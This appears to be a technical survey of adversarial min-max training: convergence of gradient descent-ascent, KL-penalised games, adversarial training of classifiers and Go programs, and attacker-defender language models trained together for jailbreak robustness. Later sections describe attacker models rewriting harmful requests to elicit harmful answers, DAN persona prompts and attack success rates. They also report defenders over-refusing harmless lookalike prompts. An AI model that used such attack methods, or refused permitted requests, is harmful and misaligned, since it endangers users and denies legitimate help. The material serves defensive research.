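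A counterexample shows that the bound on α is tight. In the hidden game u²/2 + uv − v²/2, μ = 1 and L = √2. If the optimiser makes the GDA step for uv alone, it halves the surrogate loss in every round, so α = 1/√2 = μ/L, but the players spiral outward for every η. By contrast, any α below 1 is enough for convergence when a single learner minimises a smooth loss.

Taking one gradient step per target gives ordinary GDA. Further steps reuse the same evaluation of G, so they add little computation when sampling and scoring account for most of it. In a version of matching pennies with a quadratic penalty, ten steps per target converged much faster than one. A hundred steps fitted the targets more closely than ten but converged more slowly.

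The theorem covers the number of rounds but not how long each fit takes. Each fit would be fast if the outputs always responded to changes in the weights at some minimum rate. D'Orazio and colleagues show that no smooth network whose response also has an upper limit can meet this condition if its outputs are bounded, as probabilities are. For example, the slope of a sigmoid with output u is u(1 − u), which approaches 0 as u approaches 0 or 1.

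### Wide two-layer networks

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, December 2025) gives conditions under which the outputs of wide networks keep responding to parameter changes throughout training. Its theorem covers games between two networks with one hidden layer each. The loss must be strongly convex in the defender's outputs and strongly concave in the attacker's, with a bilinear interaction between them. If an equilibrium exists, alternating GDA then converges to one exponentially fast with high probability.

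The proof combines three facts:

1. Let s be the smallest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of a player's outputs with respect to its weights. If the hidden loss is μ-strongly convex in those outputs, the player's problem satisfies the PL condition with constant μs².
2. In a wide network with random Gaussian weights, s is large at the start with high probability, and it stays large within some distance R of the starting weights.
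3. With enough width, the whole path that GDA takes is shorter than R, so the PL condition never fails.

Mourrat's counterexample showed that players moving at equal speeds can cycle even when both satisfy the PL condition. The convergence result that Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis build on avoids this with unequal step sizes, 1/ℓ for the attacker and μ²/(18ℓ³) for the defender, where μ is now the attacker's PL constant. The timescale ratio is therefore 18κ², the same order as in the guarantees for a fast attacker.

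The initial weights must also be small. If the two layers have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the product σ₁σ₂ may be at most of order 1/√(input dimension × width). The width must be at least of order μ²n³/(input dimension), where n is the number of training examples and μ again refers to the hidden loss. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so with μ = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the hidden layer would need about 40 billion units. For minimisation, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a requirement that grows only in proportion to n. Their theorem also excludes deep networks and the common ReLU activation, which isn't smooth. It shows that a neural game can be non-monotone in its weights and still converge, but real networks are far from meeting its conditions.

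### What a KL penalty does to behaviour

Language-model training already includes a penalty that adds curvature. Suppose the defender picks a distribution d over its options and the attacker picks a distribution a over its own. With a matrix M of harm scores and reference distributions d₀ and a₀, the penalised game is

dᵀMa + β KL(d‖d₀) − β KL(a‖a₀).

For any two pairs of distributions, the inner product in the definition of monotonicity equals

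β[KL(d‖d′) + KL(d′‖d) + KL(a‖a′) + KL(a′‖a)].

The terms with M cancel, as they do in every bilinear game. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds squared distances by KL divergences, shows that the remaining terms sum to at least β(‖d − d′‖² + ‖a − a′‖²). The game is therefore strongly monotone in behaviour with constant β, and its equilibrium is unique. An entropy penalty has the same effect, since it amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as the quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

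The penalty changes the game's equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose the reference defender guards against role-play 90% of the time and the reference attacker uses it half the time. Let u and v be the equilibrium probabilities that the defender guards against role-play and the attacker uses it. With a penalty strength of β = 0.05, u is about 0.505 and v about 0.446, with an exploitability of 0.06 in the unpenalised game. At β = 1, u is 0.864 and exploitability is 0.54. A strong penalty makes the game easy to solve by replacing it with one whose solution is close to the reference models.

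### Learning a Nash policy from preferences

Some alignment methods use this penalty to find an equilibrium in a game about quality instead of safety. A policy here is a model's distribution over answers to each prompt. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) let two policies compete, and a preference model estimates how often people prefer one policy's answer to the other's. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

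A Nash policy exists even when preferences form a cycle, which no single reward score can represent. In one example, three types of annotator have different tastes, so on average they prefer the second answer to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, optimising a reward model selects a single answer, while the Nash policy remains close to an even mixture.

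Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two operations. It first mixes the current policy with the reference by giving each answer a probability proportional to

(current probability)^(1 − ηβ) × (reference probability)^(ηβ).

It then multiplies each probability by e^(η × win rate), where the win rate is against the mixed policy, and rescales the results to sum to 1. After T steps, the KL divergence between the penalised equilibrium and the last iterate is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps at β = 0.1, and after about 8 million at β = 0.01, where the bias is smaller. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a related algorithm whose error shrinks by a constant factor per step, provided the step size suits the preference model.

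These guarantees assume a table with a freely adjustable probability for every answer. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed gradient steps on the parameters instead. They assume that a version of the PL condition holds with constant m, and that moving the parameters by a distance δ changes the policy by at most Gδ. Their convergence proof for plain self-play then needs

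βm ≥ G².

The condition arises because each update changes the opponent, which shifts the best response the policy is moving toward. A strong penalty limits the size of this shift. It is unknown whether the condition is necessary, but in the paper's tests on a small preference game, exploitability repeatedly rose and fell under every existing method tried.

Their remedy is a proximal-point method, which adds a second KL penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. This strengthens the penalty in each inner game without changing the solution of the overall game, because the recent version keeps moving towards that solution. The last iterate then converges without a lower limit on β, though this still requires the PL assumption. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a practical version of the method, Nash Prox. A judge model preferred its answers 56% of the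 time over those from Online IPO, which corresponds to plain self-play. The experiment didn't measure convergence.

A penalty on behaviour also helps in games with several turns. In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) describe behaviour by how often each combination of situation and action occurs, and penalise the sum of the squares of one player's frequencies. Policy-gradient methods then reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in the number of situations and actions. In a conversation, however, each possible history is a separate situation, so even with only 1,000 possible messages per turn, there are 10¹⁸ histories of six messages.

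### The AdvGame argument for a unique equilibrium

AdvGame, a method by Paulus and colleagues, starts from a harmful or benign seed request. The attacker rewrites the seed as a prompt with the same intent, and the defender answers. The defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. The attacker receives its reward when the defender does the opposite. Both players' objectives include KL penalties.

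Paulus and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is unique. If the defender's probabilities form a table, they reason, its problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt. The KL penalty gives each of these problems a single solution, which they say doesn't depend on the attacker. Once the defender is fixed, the attacker's problem splits by seed in the same way and also has a single solution.

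The split is correct, but the independence from the attacker generally isn't. The defender sees the prompt and not the seed, so its best answer depends on

m = (probability that the prompt comes from a harmful seed) / (probability that it comes from any seed),

and the attacker influences both quantities. The argument overlooks this by writing the defender's solution as a function of the prompt, the seed and the seed's class, although the defender model receives only the prompt.

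For example, a question about how to silence a door alarm could be a faithful rewrite of a burglar's request or a tenant's. Suppose the defender earns 1 for the right kind of answer and 0 for the wrong kind, and its reference model complies half the time. Its best probability of complying is

1/(1 + e^(−(1 − 2m)/β)).

At β = 0.1, this is 88% if m = 0.4 and 12% if m = 0.6. The attacker can move the defender between these two values by changing how often it turns each kind of seed into this question. The argument would hold if every prompt revealed its intent, because m would then always be 0 or 1.

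The argument uses no property of the rewards except independence, so it doesn't establish uniqueness without it. If, unlike in AdvGame, both players earned a reward whenever the defender identified the intent correctly, they could use prompt A for harmful seeds and prompt B for benign ones, or the reverse. When the two kinds of seed are equally common and both reference models give their options equal probability, there is a separate equilibrium near each convention whenever β is well below ½.

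AdvGame's opposed rewards discourage such conventions. If the defender complies more often with A, the attacker sends more harmful seeds through A, which gives the defender a reason to comply less with A. In the two-prompt game with opposed rewards, both players choose evenly in the only equilibrium. AdvGame's equilibrium may therefore be unique, but a proof would have to use the conflict between the players.

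Shared weights create the same dependence even when every prompt's intent is clear from its text. Suppose a network can't distinguish a harmful prompt from a similar benign one and complies with both at the same rate. The formula above gives its best rate, with m now the share of harmful prompts among the two. A larger network may separate this pair, but as long as shared weights force tradeoffs between prompts, the attacker's choice of prompts affects the best compromise. If the optimal defender didn't depend on that choice, then, oddly, training against any fixed attacker that sent every prompt at least occasionally would lead to the same optimal defender as training against an attacker that adapts.

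### Populations of models

Any game becomes bilinear if each player chooses a distribution over parameters, as if training a large population of models. The average loss is linear in each distribution, however irregular f is. An entropy penalty of strength ε then makes the equilibrium unique.

Mean-field Langevin descent-ascent applies gradient steps to such populations. Each defender steps down the loss averaged over all attackers, each attacker steps up the loss averaged over all defenders, and both add random noise whose variance is proportional to ε. "Mean-field" refers to the limit of infinitely large populations. If this process converges, its limit must be the unique equilibrium. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, proved that it need not converge when both populations move at the same speed. This is the result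 that Mourrat cites in his paper on the PL condition. Their game is

f(x, y) = αxy + k(x) − k(y), with k(s) = s⁴/12 − s²/2.

The function k has two minima of equal value, at √3 and −√3. Flipping the signs of both x and y leaves f unchanged, so the unique equilibrium must be symmetric. For small ε, about half of each population is near √3 and half is near −√3, and both population averages are zero.

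Without noise, two single models with parameters x and y instead approach a cycle around the origin. For large α, the cycle is nearly a circle of radius 2, and each lap takes about 2π/α units of time. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien proved that, for large enough α and small enough ε, populations that both start concentrated at a point on this cycle stay close to the cycle forever.

The cycle keeps each population together despite the noise, so the whole group moves back and forth between the two valleys instead of spreading across both. If the defenders' average is at x̄, a small deviation from it grows at a rate of about 1 − x̄². Over one lap, x̄² averages at least 3/2, so deviations shrink on average.

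The bilinear structure doesn't prevent this. The penalised loss is convex-concave when a player shifts probability directly from one set of parameters to another, but gradient steps must move each model through the parameters in between, where the curvature of f still matters.

*Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) proves convergence from starting distributions close enough to the equilibrium. It also adapts the oscillating example to parameters on a closed loop, so confining the parameters to a bounded space doesn't rule out oscillation. However, Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien cite global convergence results for versions in which one population adapts much faster than the other.

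## Adversarial training of classifiers and game-playing agents

Adversarial training of image classifiers takes the difference in speed between the players to an extreme. The attacker starts afresh on each batch of images, using the search from the first section, projected gradient ascent (PGD). Each of its steps is

y ← clip(y + α × sign(gradient of L in y)).

where α is the step size and clip enforces the limit ε. The defender then takes one step down the gradient of L in x, with y held fixed. For CIFAR-10 in 2017, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps with α = 2 and ε = 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The training loss under attack fell steadily. Their larger network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

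### Danskin's theorem

The defender's step should lower the worst-case loss Φ(x). Earlier sections used Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, only for a single best attack, but its full form also covers ties. Suppose the set of allowed attacks is closed and bounded, and the gradient of f in x exists and varies continuously with x and y. Let Y\*(x) be the set of best attacks on x. When x moves in a direction h, Φ changes at the rate

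Φ′(x; h) = max over y in Y\*(x) of ⟨∇_x f(x, y), h⟩.

With only one best attack, the maximum drops out and the defender's step is ordinary gradient descent on Φ.

Real training violates these premises. ReLU networks have points where the gradient doesn't exist, although Mądry and colleagues expect training never to land exactly on one. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out.

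An inexact attack can stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a suboptimal attack produces a zero update. The two-weight network has the same problem. With ε = 0.1 and ab = 1/1.1, the attack y = 0.1 makes the network's output exactly right, so the loss and both players' gradients are zero. The attack y = −0.1 would give a loss of about 0.0165, more than three times the lowest achievable worst-case loss of 0.005.

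Mądry and colleagues apply Danskin's theorem to a smaller set of attacks, in which the attack that PGD found is the strongest. The defender's step then lowers the loss on that attack, but there may be a stronger attack outside the set.

### When several attacks tie

The best attack may also not be unique. For this case, Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that Φ falls along the negative gradient at any best attack, if that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. The original proof puts h = ∇_x f(x, y) into Danskin's formula and finds that Φ rises along h at a rate of at least ‖h‖². This implies that Φ falls along −h if Φ is differentiable at x, but not if it has a kink there.

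Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a simple version of the counterexample. Let f(x, y) = xy with y between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is Φ(x) = |x|. At x = 0, every attack gives the same loss. If the attacker picks y = 1, the gradient in x is 1, and a defender with step size η moves to x = −η. This raises the worst-case loss from 0 to η, however small η is.

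In that example the defender was already at the minimum, so no other step would have helped. A second parameter gives a case where progress was possible:

f(x, y) = x₂ + (3y − 1)x₁, with y between 0 and 1.

Here Φ(x) = x₂ + max(2x₁, −x₁), and all attacks give the same loss at the origin. The gradient there for the attack y = 1 is (2, 1), and a step against it leads to (−2η, −η), which raises Φ from 0 to η. A step to (0, −η) would lower Φ to −η. The defender can find this direction by averaging the gradients at the two extreme attacks, (2, 1) and (−1, 1), with weights ⅓ and ⅔.

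Exact ties may be rare, but near ties have a similar effect when steps are finite. At the point (s, 0) with a small s > 0, y = 1 is the only best attack and the theorem applies, yet the step still raises Φ if η > 3s. Near ties are probably common, since Cevher's measurements and Mądry and colleagues' repeated searches both turned up separate attacks with similar losses.

Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method based on the correct reading of Danskin's theorem. On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD training early on, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale signals using batch statistics). With ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training did better, which they say current theory cannot explain.

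Some of DDi's apparent gains on text are also illusory. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a DDi-trained classifier of film reviews kept 66.7% accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack. When the attacker rescaled the classifier's confidence during the search, its accuracy fell to 22.9%, close to the 21.1% of a classifier trained without attacks. DDi training had made the classifier so overconfident that its outputs gave the attacker little information about which changes helped.

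### A linear classifier that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a game in which training can fail even when both players respond perfectly. The label c is 1 or −1. Each feature uᵢ has the average value cμᵢ and is independent of the other features once the label is known. The classifier predicts the sign of x·u, and the defender minimises the average of

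max(0, 1 − c x·(u + y)) + (λ/2)‖x‖².

The attacker may change each feature by up to ε. Its strongest attack is y = −cε sign(x), which pushes every feature against the sign of its weight. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then push its average to zero or beyond. The loss is convex in both x and y, so the game isn't convex-concave.

The players take turns, each playing a full best response to the other's last move. A small example has two deterministic features, u = (c, c/2), with ε = 0.8 and λ = 0.02. The first feature is robust and the second is not. The table shows what happens for label 1 if the defender starts with positive weights. The margin is c x·(u + y) under the strongest attack on the new weights, and a negative margin means a wrong prediction.

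| Round | Shift of feature 2 | Features after the attack | Defender's best response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | (0.2, −0.3) | (1.54, −2.31) | −2.69 |
| 2 | +0.8 | (0.2, 1.3) | (0.12, 0.75) | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.8 | (0.2, −0.3) | (1.54, −2.31) | −2.69 |
| Equilibrium | −0.5 | (0.2, 0) | (5, 0) | 1 |

After the attack in round 1, the second feature correlates negatively with the label, so the defender gives it a negative weight. The attacker then pushes the feature in the other direction, which makes it look much more informative than it is, and the defender gives it a positive weight. The cycle repeats every two rounds, and each classifier misclassifies every example under the next attack.

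At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the second feature by exactly the amount that removes its information, so the defender has no reason to use it. Once the feature's weight is zero, a larger shift would neither help nor hurt the attacker, but it would give the defender a reason to use the feature again. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game always has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. All its equilibria share the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every non-robust feature.

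The general non-convergence proof uses the same change of sign. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight is zero or negative in the next, and vice versa. The weights can therefore converge only if the non-robust features' weights shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for data with one robust feature that is sometimes wrong and many weakly informative non-robust ones, if λ and the number of features are large enough. The defender then always keeps a minimum share of its weight on the non-robust features.

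Their remedy, optimal adversarial training (OAT), substitutes the formula for the strongest attack into the loss:

max(0, 1 − c x·u + ε‖x‖₁) + (λ/2)‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The defender now minimises Φ directly, and the solution ignores the non-robust features.

An experiment compared the two methods on synthetic data with 2,000 features, where the robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, the others had μ = 0.01, and ε was 0.02. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unmodified data and 0% under attack, while OAT reached 70% on both. The experiment's settings don't meet the theorem's sufficient condition, so alternating training can also fail in cases the proof doesn't cover.

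They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset, with five gradient steps per round and ε = 64/255. After ten rounds, OAT had about 80% accuracy under attack and alternating training had 20%. But with only one gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by 10 points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20 points.

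Danskin's theorem explains this result, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. When the defender takes one step per new attack, both methods follow the gradient of Φ wherever no weight is exactly zero. They differ only when the defender keeps training on an attack that its own updates have made obsolete. The non-convergence theorem doesn't describe standard adversarial training, which computes a new attack for every step. It is more relevant to methods that keep the attacker fixed for many defender updates.

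### Treating the attacker as a fixed algorithm

Since no attacker can find the true maximum for a large network, the defender could instead optimise against the algorithm that the attacker actually runs. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, let A(x) be the attack that this algorithm produces, for example after T steps of gradient ascent from a random start. The defender minimises

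g(x) = E[ f(x, A(x)) ],

which is an ordinary function of x. Its gradient is the average of two terms. The first is ∇_x f(x, A(x)), which standard adversarial training uses. The second multiplies ∇_y f by the derivative of A, and measures how the attack would change if the defender's weights changed.

In the game f(x, y) = xy, restarting the attacker stops the cycling because the attack no longer depends on where the attacker was in the previous round. Suppose the attacker starts at a random y₀ with average zero and takes T steps of size η. It ends at A(x) = y₀ + Tηx, so on average g(x) = Tηx², which has its minimum at the equilibrium x = 0. The first term of the gradient averages Tηx and the full gradient averages 2Tηx, so both lead to x = 0, the full gradient twice as fast. Fiez and colleagues saw the same pattern in the one-parameter GAN described earlier, where both versions converged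 and the full gradient was faster.

The theorem assumes that f is bounded and smooth and that A changes smoothly with x. Under these assumptions, stochastic gradient descent reaches a nearly stationary point of g, and the Moreau envelope of g falls almost steadily on average, which rules out limit cycles. Reducing the target gradient tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps. The result also covers an attacker that runs several algorithms and keeps the strongest attack.

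The constants in the theorem can be very large. If ℓ is the smoothness constant of f, a small change in x can produce a change in the attack up to (1 + ηℓ)^T times as large, or about 1,000 times for T = 10 and ηℓ = 1. When f is concave in y, the factor is only ηℓT = 10. The theorem also excludes algorithms that project onto a constraint set, including PGD, so an experiment on MNIST used gradient ascent without projection. The gradients in that experiment did not grow exponentially with T, and training with the full gradient produced a more robust classifier than the standard update.

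The greater drawback is that the guarantee applies to g, not Φ. A low g means that this algorithm finds no damaging attack, though another might. The second term of the gradient can worsen this problem because it rewards weights that mislead the attacker's search just as much as weights that remove the vulnerability.

### Catastrophic and robust overfitting

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full ε in a single step. The network's accuracy was 95.1% under this attack and 90.3% on unmodified images, but 0.0% against seven-step PGD with the same ε. They attribute this robustness to one algorithm but not the other to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, which the network had learned to recognise.

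Researchers now call this kind of collapse catastrophic overfitting. It is a failure of the game, because the defender exploits a weakness in the attacker's algorithm. A stronger attack should reveal it even on the training images.

Robust overfitting is mainly a failure of generalisation. Late in training, accuracy under the same attack keeps rising on training images but falls on test images. The game may still contribute. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes robust overfitting to an imbalance between the players, in which the defender memorises non-robust features after its learning rate drops. The paper compares this with Balcan and colleagues' result, where the defender also keeps fitting features the attacker can overturn. But neither kind of overfitting requires the players to cycle.

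### Different objectives for the two players

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace robust overfitting and other weaknesses to the zero-sum formulation. The goal is to reduce classification error, but this error jumps between 0 and 1 and provides no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so a defender that makes it small also makes the error small. But an attacker may make it large without causing any error.

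Suppose a classifier chooses among three classes. Under one attack, it assigns a probability of 0.40 to the correct class and 0.30 to each of the others. Under another, it assigns 0.45 to the correct class and 0.55 to one wrong class. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first attack, because its cross-entropy is higher (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second causes a mistake.

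For each wrong class, Robey and colleagues' attacker instead searches for the attack that maximises the margin by which that class's score exceeds the correct class's score. It then keeps the attack with the largest margin, which also maximises the classification error. Robey and colleagues call this the best targeted attack (BETA). With ten classes, it requires nine searches per image instead of one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting image, so the game is general-sum.

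BETA matched and sometimes beat the best existing attacks, while the classifiers trained with it were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. Robey and colleagues also report no robust overfitting, and Cevher's learning curves for CIFAR-10 show none either. This is some evidence that the attacker's objective contributes to robust overfitting, but BETA also searches harder than a single PGD run, which might explain part of the difference. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the case for separate objectives and describes BETA's robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive.

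The new formulation gives the attacker a better objective, but Danskin's theorem no longer justifies the defender's step. The attack no longer maximises the loss that the defender minimises, so the step need not follow the gradient of a worst-case loss, even when the attack is exact and unique. This problem does not arise with two classes, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin and both objectives select the same attack.

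### Go programs

The board game Go avoids several of these difficulties. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) uses it because it is zero-sum, programs already play far better than people on average, and robustness doesn't have to reduce ordinary playing strength. Go also has a finite number of positions and no hidden information, so in principle a strategy exists that no opponent can beat more than half the time when the players alternate colours. If training fails to produce a robust program, the reason can't be that no equilibrium exists.

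Wang and colleagues trained attackers that exploited blind spots in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. A 2024 study later tested three defences, including repeated adversarial training and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. One defended program withstood the original attack. The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker against it, using 8% of the compute the defence had required, and the attacker won again with a slight variant of its old strategy.

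The Go defence blocked one form of the attack but left a closely related form open, whereas in the cycle between role-play and disguised spelling, an old weakness returns after the training data shift to other attacks. Fictitious play, which trains against a record of past opponents, is designed to prevent old weaknesses from returning, but that record would not include a variant that no past opponent has used. By these figures, an attacker could run about twelve rounds of fine-tuning with the resources needed for one defence.

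## Attacker and defender language models trained together

In the Go experiments, an attacker that kept training after the defence was finished won again. Several groups now train an attacker and a defender language model in the same run, so that each keeps adapting to the other. Earlier sections covered the theory behind three of these systems: Self-RedTeam by Liu and colleagues, AdvGame by Paulus and colleagues, and MAGIC by Wen and colleagues. A fourth is AdvGRPO, by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The largest is GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the system used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

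### The training loop and its update rules

Most of these systems, like AdvGame, start each round from a harmful or harmless seed request, which the attacker rewrites without changing its intent. The defender answers, a judge model assesses the result, and an update rule changes the attacker, the defender, or both.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples G texts for the same input and compares their rewards. Text i gets the advantage

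Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The model's parameters then move to increase the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ),

minus a KL penalty. Here ρᵢ is the text's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and the clip removes the incentive to change that probability by much more than a fraction ε. If one attack in a group of eight succeeds and only success counts, its advantage is √7 ≈ 2.6, and each failed attack gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

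Direct preference optimisation (DPO) only needs the judge to say which of two texts is better. The earlier formula for a best response under a KL penalty of strength β implies that, up to a constant, a text's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the best policy's probability for it and the reference model's. If π is the model being trained, π₀ the reference model, w the preferred text and l the rejected one, DPO minimises

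−log σ( β[ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ),

where σ is the sigmoid. This raises the probability of w relative to l. The two texts may come from any model, whereas GRPO needs texts from the current model or a very recent version of it.

An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a second copy of the weights that slowly follows the trained ones. With a decay rate of 0.95, each step replaces the copy with 95% of its old value plus 5% of the newest weights. The copy then lags the trained weights by about 19 steps on average.

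| System | Players | Rewards | Update rule | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | one shared model | zero-sum, plus terms for format and intent | REINFORCE++ | together |
| AdvGame | two models | general-sum | DPO with EMA | together |
| MAGIC | two models | zero-sum, plus a format term for the attacker | GRPO | in turns |
| AdvGRPO | two models | several separate rewards | GRPO | in turns |
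| GPT-Red | one attacker, many defenders | usually general-sum | reinforcement learning | together |

*Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a similar loop converges to a Nash equilibrium under assumptions it describes as mild. Such a proof must assume more than smoothness, because GDA fails to converge even on the smooth function f = xy. The evidence about convergence for the five systems in the table comes from experiments.

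### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam gives a single model different instructions for attacking and defending. Half of the seed prompts go to the attacker for rewriting, and the rest go straight to the defender. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. In both roles, the model reasons in private before it writes.

The update rule, REINFORCE++, resembles GRPO but compares rewards across a whole batch. Liu and colleagues found it critical to do this separately for each role. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the defender wins 90% of the time. If the two roles shared one average, it would be 0, so nearly every answer would get an advantage of 1 and nearly every attack −1. Separate averages compare attacks only with other attacks, so a failed attack gets −0.33 and a successful one gets 3. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average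 gradient, so the benefit probably comes from less noise.

When the attacker and defender share weights, their updates can cancel, and normalisation doesn't prevent this. In the game f = xy, if both players use the same number θ, so that x = y = θ, the defender's step changes θ by −ηθ and the attacker's changes it by +ηθ. The steps cancel exactly, so θ never changes, although only θ = 0 is an equilibrium. A language model can behave differently under different instructions, so the cancellation won't be exact, but Wen and colleagues cite such gradient conflicts as a reason to use two models.

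Sharing one model also makes the training curves harder to interpret. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved. The defender may have become robust, or its training may have made the shared model worse at writing attacks. Tests with outside attackers suggest that effective attacks remained. Against the 14-billion-parameter defender, a method that repeatedly refines a single prompt succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8% before training. A multi-turn attacker with ten plans for each of 50 harmful goals succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

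In the comparison runs, an attacker trained alone kept a high success rate against its frozen opponent, but its rewrites strayed from the seed prompt's intent much more often than with self-play. A defender trained alone overfitted to its fixed attacks. This explains the gap reported in the first section, where that defender gave harmful answers to 51% of adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, compared with 27% for the defender trained with self-play. Self-play took about 45% longer.

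Both of these defenders had become worse at ordinary conversation. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of a GPT-4-class model 37% of the time, but this fell to 21% after self-play. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data restored the preference rate to 38%, but also raised the harmful-answer rate from 27% to 37%. The corresponding defender trained without an adapting attacker still had a harmful-answer rate of 51%, so the advantage of self-play shrank from 24 percentage points to 13.

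### Separate models and a general-sum reward

AdvGame updates separate attacker and defender models in the same loop. Paulus and colleagues avoid a zero-sum reward because the attacker could earn it by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good deflection. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. A judge compares two answers to the same prompt, then compares two of the attacker's prompts using the better answer to each. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly improved defender, which the ablations suggest helps a little.

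The main experiment trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one as attacker and one as defender. One test used harmful requests from HarmBench, wrapped in attacks that other researchers had already computed. The defender gave harmful answers to 4.7% of these prompts, compared with 31.6% for the original model. On WildJailbreak, the rate fell from 69.6% to 8.5%, while the defender still answered 94% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

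Attacks aimed directly at the finished defender did better. Two methods that refine readable prompts succeeded on 7% and 10% of HarmBench goals, and AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11% with ten tries per goal. A gradient-based search that can produce unreadable text succeeded on 25%. The trained attacker was therefore not a best response among all possible texts. It may have been close to one among fluent texts, which are the only kind that incur a low KL penalty and the kind AdvGame aims to defend against.

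A variant trained with GRPO fluctuated much more than the DPO version. With Llama-3.1-8B, its ASR on WildJailbreak was only 1.5%, largely because the defender refused so many prompts. It complied with just 46% of the harmless lookalikes, compared with 99% for the original model.

### Why averaging mattered more than an adapting attacker

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of the DPO version one at a time and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, DAN is a set of prompts that ask a model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Each figure is the percentage of prompts that got a harmful answer.

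| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Pointwise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No EMA | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The fixed attacker learned the required output format but not how to attack better. This made almost no difference on HarmBench. The gap of 0.4 percentage points could easily be chance, because Liu and colleagues' version of the test has 1,500 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about half a point.

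HarmBench is also poorly suited to measuring the benefit of an adapting attacker, because its attacks are fixed and target other models. A defender may learn to resist them from any reasonable variety of rewritten requests. On WildJailbreak, however, training against a fixed attacker nearly doubled the ASR. Tests with attacks aimed at the finished defender would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report them for the ablated versions.

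Removing EMA worsened results on all three tests. In the full method, the averaged models write the prompts and answers on which both players train, whereas without EMA the current models write them. Paulus and colleagues suggest that training then overfits to recent changes and becomes unstable. That would harm the defender whatever attacks it faces, which could explain why removing EMA has a much larger effect than keeping the attacker fixed. The full method also returns the averaged models, so part of the gain may come from averaging the final weights.

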